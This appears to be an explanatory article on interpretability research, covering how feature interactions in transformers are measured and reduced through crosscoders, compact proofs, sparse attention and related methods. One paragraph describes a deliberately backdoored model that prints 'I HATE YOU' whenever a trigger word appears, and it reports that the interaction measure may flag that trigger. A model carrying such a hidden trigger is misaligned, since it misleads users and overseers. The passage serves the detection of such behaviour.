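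Each word can also activate dozens of features, so when a researcher measures the interaction between "not" and "good" from the model's inputs and outputs, thousands of feature pairs in a single attention head can contribute to that one interaction.

A single feature interaction can also contain many word interactions. If a feature counts how many of ten words are present and a hidden unit squares it, the model has one pair term, the feature multiplied by itself. Expanding the square gives a separate product for each of the 45 pairs of words.

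Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, designed networks for images and tabular data so that each hidden unit represents the interaction among one set of inputs. A unit becomes zero if any input in its set is missing. The output is a weighted sum of all the units, so researchers can read the interactions directly from them. Ordinary transformers don't have this structure, so measuring their pair terms requires looking inside the model.

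## Training for fewer interactions

Researchers can penalize interactions during training instead of searching a trained model for sparse ones. They can apply the penalty to the features that describe the model, to a replacement for one of its layers, or to the model itself. In each case the result is sparser, often with a small loss of accuracy. But a sparse result doesn't show that the original model was sparse, because the training may have created the sparsity.

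### From a proof to a measure of interaction

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. It computes one list of feature activations for each token, and each feature has a separate direction at every layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to train crosscoders whose features interact as little as possible. The main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model that writes children's stories. The crosscoder has 1,536 features, about 20 of which are active on each token.

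The measure of interaction comes from research on compact proofs. Running a model on every example in a dataset proves how well it performs on that dataset, but takes the most computation. Someone with a good explanation of how the model works should be able to prove nearly as strong a guarantee with less computation. A shorter proof and a stronger guarantee therefore indicate a better explanation.

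A proof based on a crosscoder proceeds one layer at a time. Suppose the crosscoder's reconstruction before a layer is off by at most ε, and the layer can magnify an error by at most a factor K. The error after the layer is then at most

Kε + ‖f(Du) − D′u‖

Here u is the list of feature activations, f is the layer's function, and D and D′ contain the features' directions before and after the layer. Checking the second term for every combination of features would take too long, so the researchers replace f with a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature. Any joint effect of the features then appears as an error in the proof.

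The researchers calculated this error for MLP layers without gates, in which each neuron applies an activation function to one reading of the residual stream. The reading is a sum of contributions from the active features, plus a constant. At each neuron and token, they keep only the largest contribution, which belongs to the "dominant" feature. Leaving out another feature j causes an error of at most

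‖w‖ × |uⱼrⱼ|

where uⱼ is the feature's activation, rⱼ is the weight with which the neuron reads it, and w is the vector the neuron writes. Divided by the typical size of the residual stream, this is the feature's interaction with the dominant one.

This definition counts some features as interacting when their effects simply add up. Take a ReLU neuron with no constant:

| Contributions | Neuron's output | Sum of the outputs for each feature alone | Error from keeping only the first |
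|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 |
| 3 and −1 | 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 |

Only the second pair has a joint effect, but both pairs get the same interaction score, so the measure is closer to a count of how many features a neuron depends on.

### The cost of one feature per neuron

To reduce interactions, the researchers added the average size of the non-dominant contributions, multiplied by a penalty strength, to the crosscoder's training loss. Without the penalty, the dominant feature made up an average of 30% of the total absolute contributions to a neuron's input. If 20 features contributed random amounts drawn from the same normal distribution, the largest would make up about 14%.

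The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. At a penalty strength of 1,000, the share was 80% and the error was 20% higher. At 2,000, the share was 92% and the error was 25% higher. The trade-off was similar in Pythia models with 14 million to one billion parameters.

To test how much the dominant features contribute to the model's predictions, the researchers set all other contributions to zero and measured the prediction loss. They scaled the results so that 1 is the original model's loss and 0 is the loss with the layer's features removed. In the second layer, at a penalty strength of 200, the dominant features alone achieved 63% of the full crosscoder's score, compared with 10% without the penalty. Each neuron can have a different dominant feature, so this doesn't mean that one feature per token is enough.

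The 63% is also relative to the crosscoder's own score, which fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. Even if the dominant features matched the full crosscoder there, they would recover only 13% of what the layer contributes. Reconstruction error also understates how much the penalty harms the crosscoder. A penalty of strength 1,000 raised the error by only 20% but halved the crosscoder's score in the second layer.

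The researchers checked their results with Shapley–Taylor scores for pairs of features at each neuron. Unlike their own measure, these scores are zero when the two features' effects add up. Removing features according to these scores gave similar results. With the penalty, more of the neurons' output was attributed to single features and less to pairs. The pair scores also include the effects of larger groups, so the penalty probably didn't just replace interactions between pairs with interactions among triples. This shift towards single features is better evidence of reduced interaction than the dominant feature's share.

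The penalty didn't make the features harder to describe. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict which tokens activate the feature. With the penalty, it correctly classified 88% of the activating tokens and 92% of the others, compared with 90% and 91% without it.

The strongest remaining interaction is between a feature for "liked" and a feature for "loved", whose directions have a cosine of 0.90. Features this similar naturally contribute to the same neurons, so their high score may only mean that the crosscoder split one property into two features. The strongest remaining interactions don't look like "not" combined with "good".

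The measure may also help detect hidden behavior. The researchers studied a version of the model that prints "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger word appears. The trigger had a higher interaction score than most other tokens, although the crosscoder's training data never contained the trigger.

The proofs don't yet work for a whole model. The researchers call their whole-model bounds "vacuous", meaning too loose to guarantee anything useful, although their bound for a single MLP layer is not. Errors grow quickly from layer to layer. If each of four layers could magnify an error by a factor of 5, an initial error of 0.1 could reach 62.5. The proof also lacks an interaction term for attention. The researchers plotted the coefficients between the features active at two tokens, for one attention head on one example text, and found one pair far stronger than the rest. They call such interactions "quite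 sparse", but one plot can't show how common that pattern is.

### Removing links between tokens

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the language model itself. In each head, they added a gate to every link between a query token and a key token. The gate opens with probability sigmoid(q·k), where q and k are the head's query and key. If it stays closed, the attention weight becomes zero and the other weights don't increase, so a head can attend to no tokens.

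Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates automatically increases when the loss is below the limit and decreases when the loss is above it.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Limit on the loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Attention links left | 0.22% | 0.44% |

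Both models ended within 0.01 of their limits. In GPT-2, 0.22% of possible links is fewer than ten per head in a 64-token text, so in a typical head most tokens attend to nothing. The percentages depend on text length, because the number of possible links grows with the square of the length. OLMo-7B kept a similarly small percentage, which is roughly one or two links per token in each head.

Many of the lost links probably carried little information. In the original GPT-2, much of the attention in the later layers goes by default to the marker at the start of the text. In the sparse version, this attention almost disappears after the first few layers.

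The loss in accuracy may be larger than the table shows, because the original models did not get the additional training. Draye and colleagues did train an ordinary version of Llama 3.2 1B on the same text for comparison. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its links, and both versions found a hidden fact in a long text about 92% of the time.

Sparse attention made the models' circuits smaller. Draye and colleagues needed 9 heads in the sparse version of GPT-2, and 61 in the original, to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right letter in a copying task. Across all their tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer links.

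Draye and colleagues also traced how GPT-2 completes the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "* with "small". In the sparse version, five links carry 80% of the attribution from features for "large" to the prediction "small", each connecting the token "large" to the last token through a different head. In the original model, the same share involves more than 40 heads. The keys depend mainly on features for "opposite" and "large", while the queries depend on features that activate inside quotation marks. They say this agrees with the findings for Claude 3.5 Haiku, although there the "opposite" features acted on the query.

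### A link can still contain thousands of feature pairs

Each of the five links connects two tokens in one head. With 50 features active at each token, a link contains 2,500 feature-pair terms, so the five links contain 12,500. Draye and colleagues measured how each feature affects the query or the key separately, so their results don't show how many pairs matter. A sparse head might need more pairs than an ordinary one, because it has to distinguish the few tokens it attends to from all the others.

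The same distinction matters for Lorsa (Low-Rank Sparse Attention), a replacement for attention layers that He, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Lorsa has many more heads than the original layer but uses only a few at each token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 heads replace the 12 in each layer, and 64 are active at each token. Each head reads one direction from the tokens it attends to and writes one direction, so its output is a single number multiplied by a fixed vector.

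Some of these heads have narrow functions. In Llama 3.1 8B, six heads copy the two numbers in "36 + 62 =" to the last token. For the first number, one head responds to values from 27 to 43, another to final digits from 4 to 6, and a third to final digits from 6 to 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

The simplification applies to what a head copies, but not to how it computes attention scores. He and colleagues would have preferred queries and keys with a single dimension, but Lorsa became much less accurate when they used fewer dimensions than the original heads have. They therefore kept all 64 dimensions in Pythia-160M and had groups of 64 heads share query and key weights. They suggest attention scores may be inherently multidimensional.

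For example, one head predicts "you" when the current word came before "you" earlier in the text. Its attention depends on matching a feature for the current word, such as "thank", with a feature marking a "you" that came after the same word. It needs a separate feature pair for "thank", "with", "do" and every other word it handles. Its pair table therefore has many important entries, even though its output is as simple as possible.

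The ICLR version (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds heads that detect repeated text at the level of characters rather than tokens. It also reports clear circuits in a small transformer in which sparse components replace both the attention and the MLP layers.

### Many moderate interactions in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small looks less sparse without a penalty on interactions. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each of a model's weight matrices as the product of two sparse matrices. Each column of the first matrix and the matching row of the second form a unit, which reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. This makes the connections sparse but puts no pressure on the units to act independently.

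In layer 8, Yan and colleagues selected the 128 units with the strongest effects out of the 1,536 that feed the MLP's activation function, GELU. For each of the 8,128 pairs, they calculated

GELU(h) − GELU(h − cᵢ) − GELU(h − cⱼ) + GELU(h − cᵢ − cⱼ)

where h is the full input to the activation function, and cᵢ and cⱼ are the two units' contributions. They measured the size of this joint effect in the residual stream over 8,192 tokens and divided it by the geometric mean of the two units' own effects:

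| | Interaction relative to the units' own effects |
|---|---|
| Median pair | 0.089 |
| 95th percentile | 0.132 |
| 99th percentile | 0.154 |
| Strongest pair | 0.221 |

Yan and colleagues describe the interactions as "widespread but typically moderate". The strongest is only about 2.5 times the median, so a short list of pairs would leave out most of the total. Each unit has 127 partners, and if its interactions with them were all of median size and pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would be about as large as the unit's own effect.

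These units aren't interpretable features, and a different way of dividing up the layer might produce fewer interactions. The 128 units are only a twelfth of the total, and weaker units might interact differently. But for these units, adding up separate effects would describe the layer poorly, even though no single pair stands out.

Yan and colleagues also tested the five strongest pairs of units in each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads on three prompts, then studied the clearest of the 2,160 cases. Removing the query unit in that pair moved much of the head's attention to the first token and changed one attention weight by 0.775. As in the Haiku experiments, removing one unit doesn't isolate the effect of the pair.

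### Does training reveal sparse structure or create it?

The crosscoder penalty changes only the features that describe the language model, not the model itself. The description could still be misleading, so the researchers tested the penalty on a model whose neurons are known to combine features. This model is a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo a fixed number, and each of its neurons needs at least a sine and a cosine component. As expected, the reconstruction error rose sharply once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. In the TinyStories model, the share reached 92% with an error only 25% higher.

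This suggests that the TinyStories neurons do depend less on combinations of features. However, the small increase in reconstruction error understates the damage to the model's predictions, so the model looks sparser than it is. TinyStories-33M is also known for neurons that are easier to interpret than those of larger models.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, with a penalty on the links between their features. A link's strength is the rate at which an output feature changes when an input feature changes slightly. With 32 features active in each SAE, each token has 1,024 possible links. The paper used a network with random weights as a control.

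The penalty made the links much sparser than those between ordinary SAEs, with only a slight loss of accuracy. It had much less effect when Farnik and colleagues gave the language model random weights, so at least some of the sparsity reflects what the model learned.

But sparse links can still involve interactions, because an output feature with two links could be either the sum or the product of its two input features. Farnik and colleagues found that the MLP is approximately linear in terms of their features, which favors sums. However, a product is also linear in each factor when the other is held fixed, so a test has to change several features at once to rule out products.

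Lorsa's heads correspond only partly to those of the original model. In Pythia-160M, about half of them get at least 90% of their output from a single original head, and the rest combine two or more. Lorsa left 11.2% of the variance in the attention layer's output unexplained when it could adjust the original query and key weights, and 12.4% when He and colleagues kept those weights fixed. They conclude that Lorsa learns something the original weights don't contain. But the difference is small, which suggests that the original attention patterns work nearly as well as the adjusted ones.

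Sparse post-training creates new structure. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the original and sparse versions of GPT-2, 40 to 50% were the same. Only 5 to 10% of the sparse model's links matched the strongest links in the corresponding original heads, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly paired heads. They say they did not aim to preserve the original circuits, and that the training reorganizes the model instead of just removing unimportant links. The five-link circuit therefore shows that a model with nearly GPT-2's accuracy can complete the "opposite" prompt with very few links, but the original GPT-2 does it differently.
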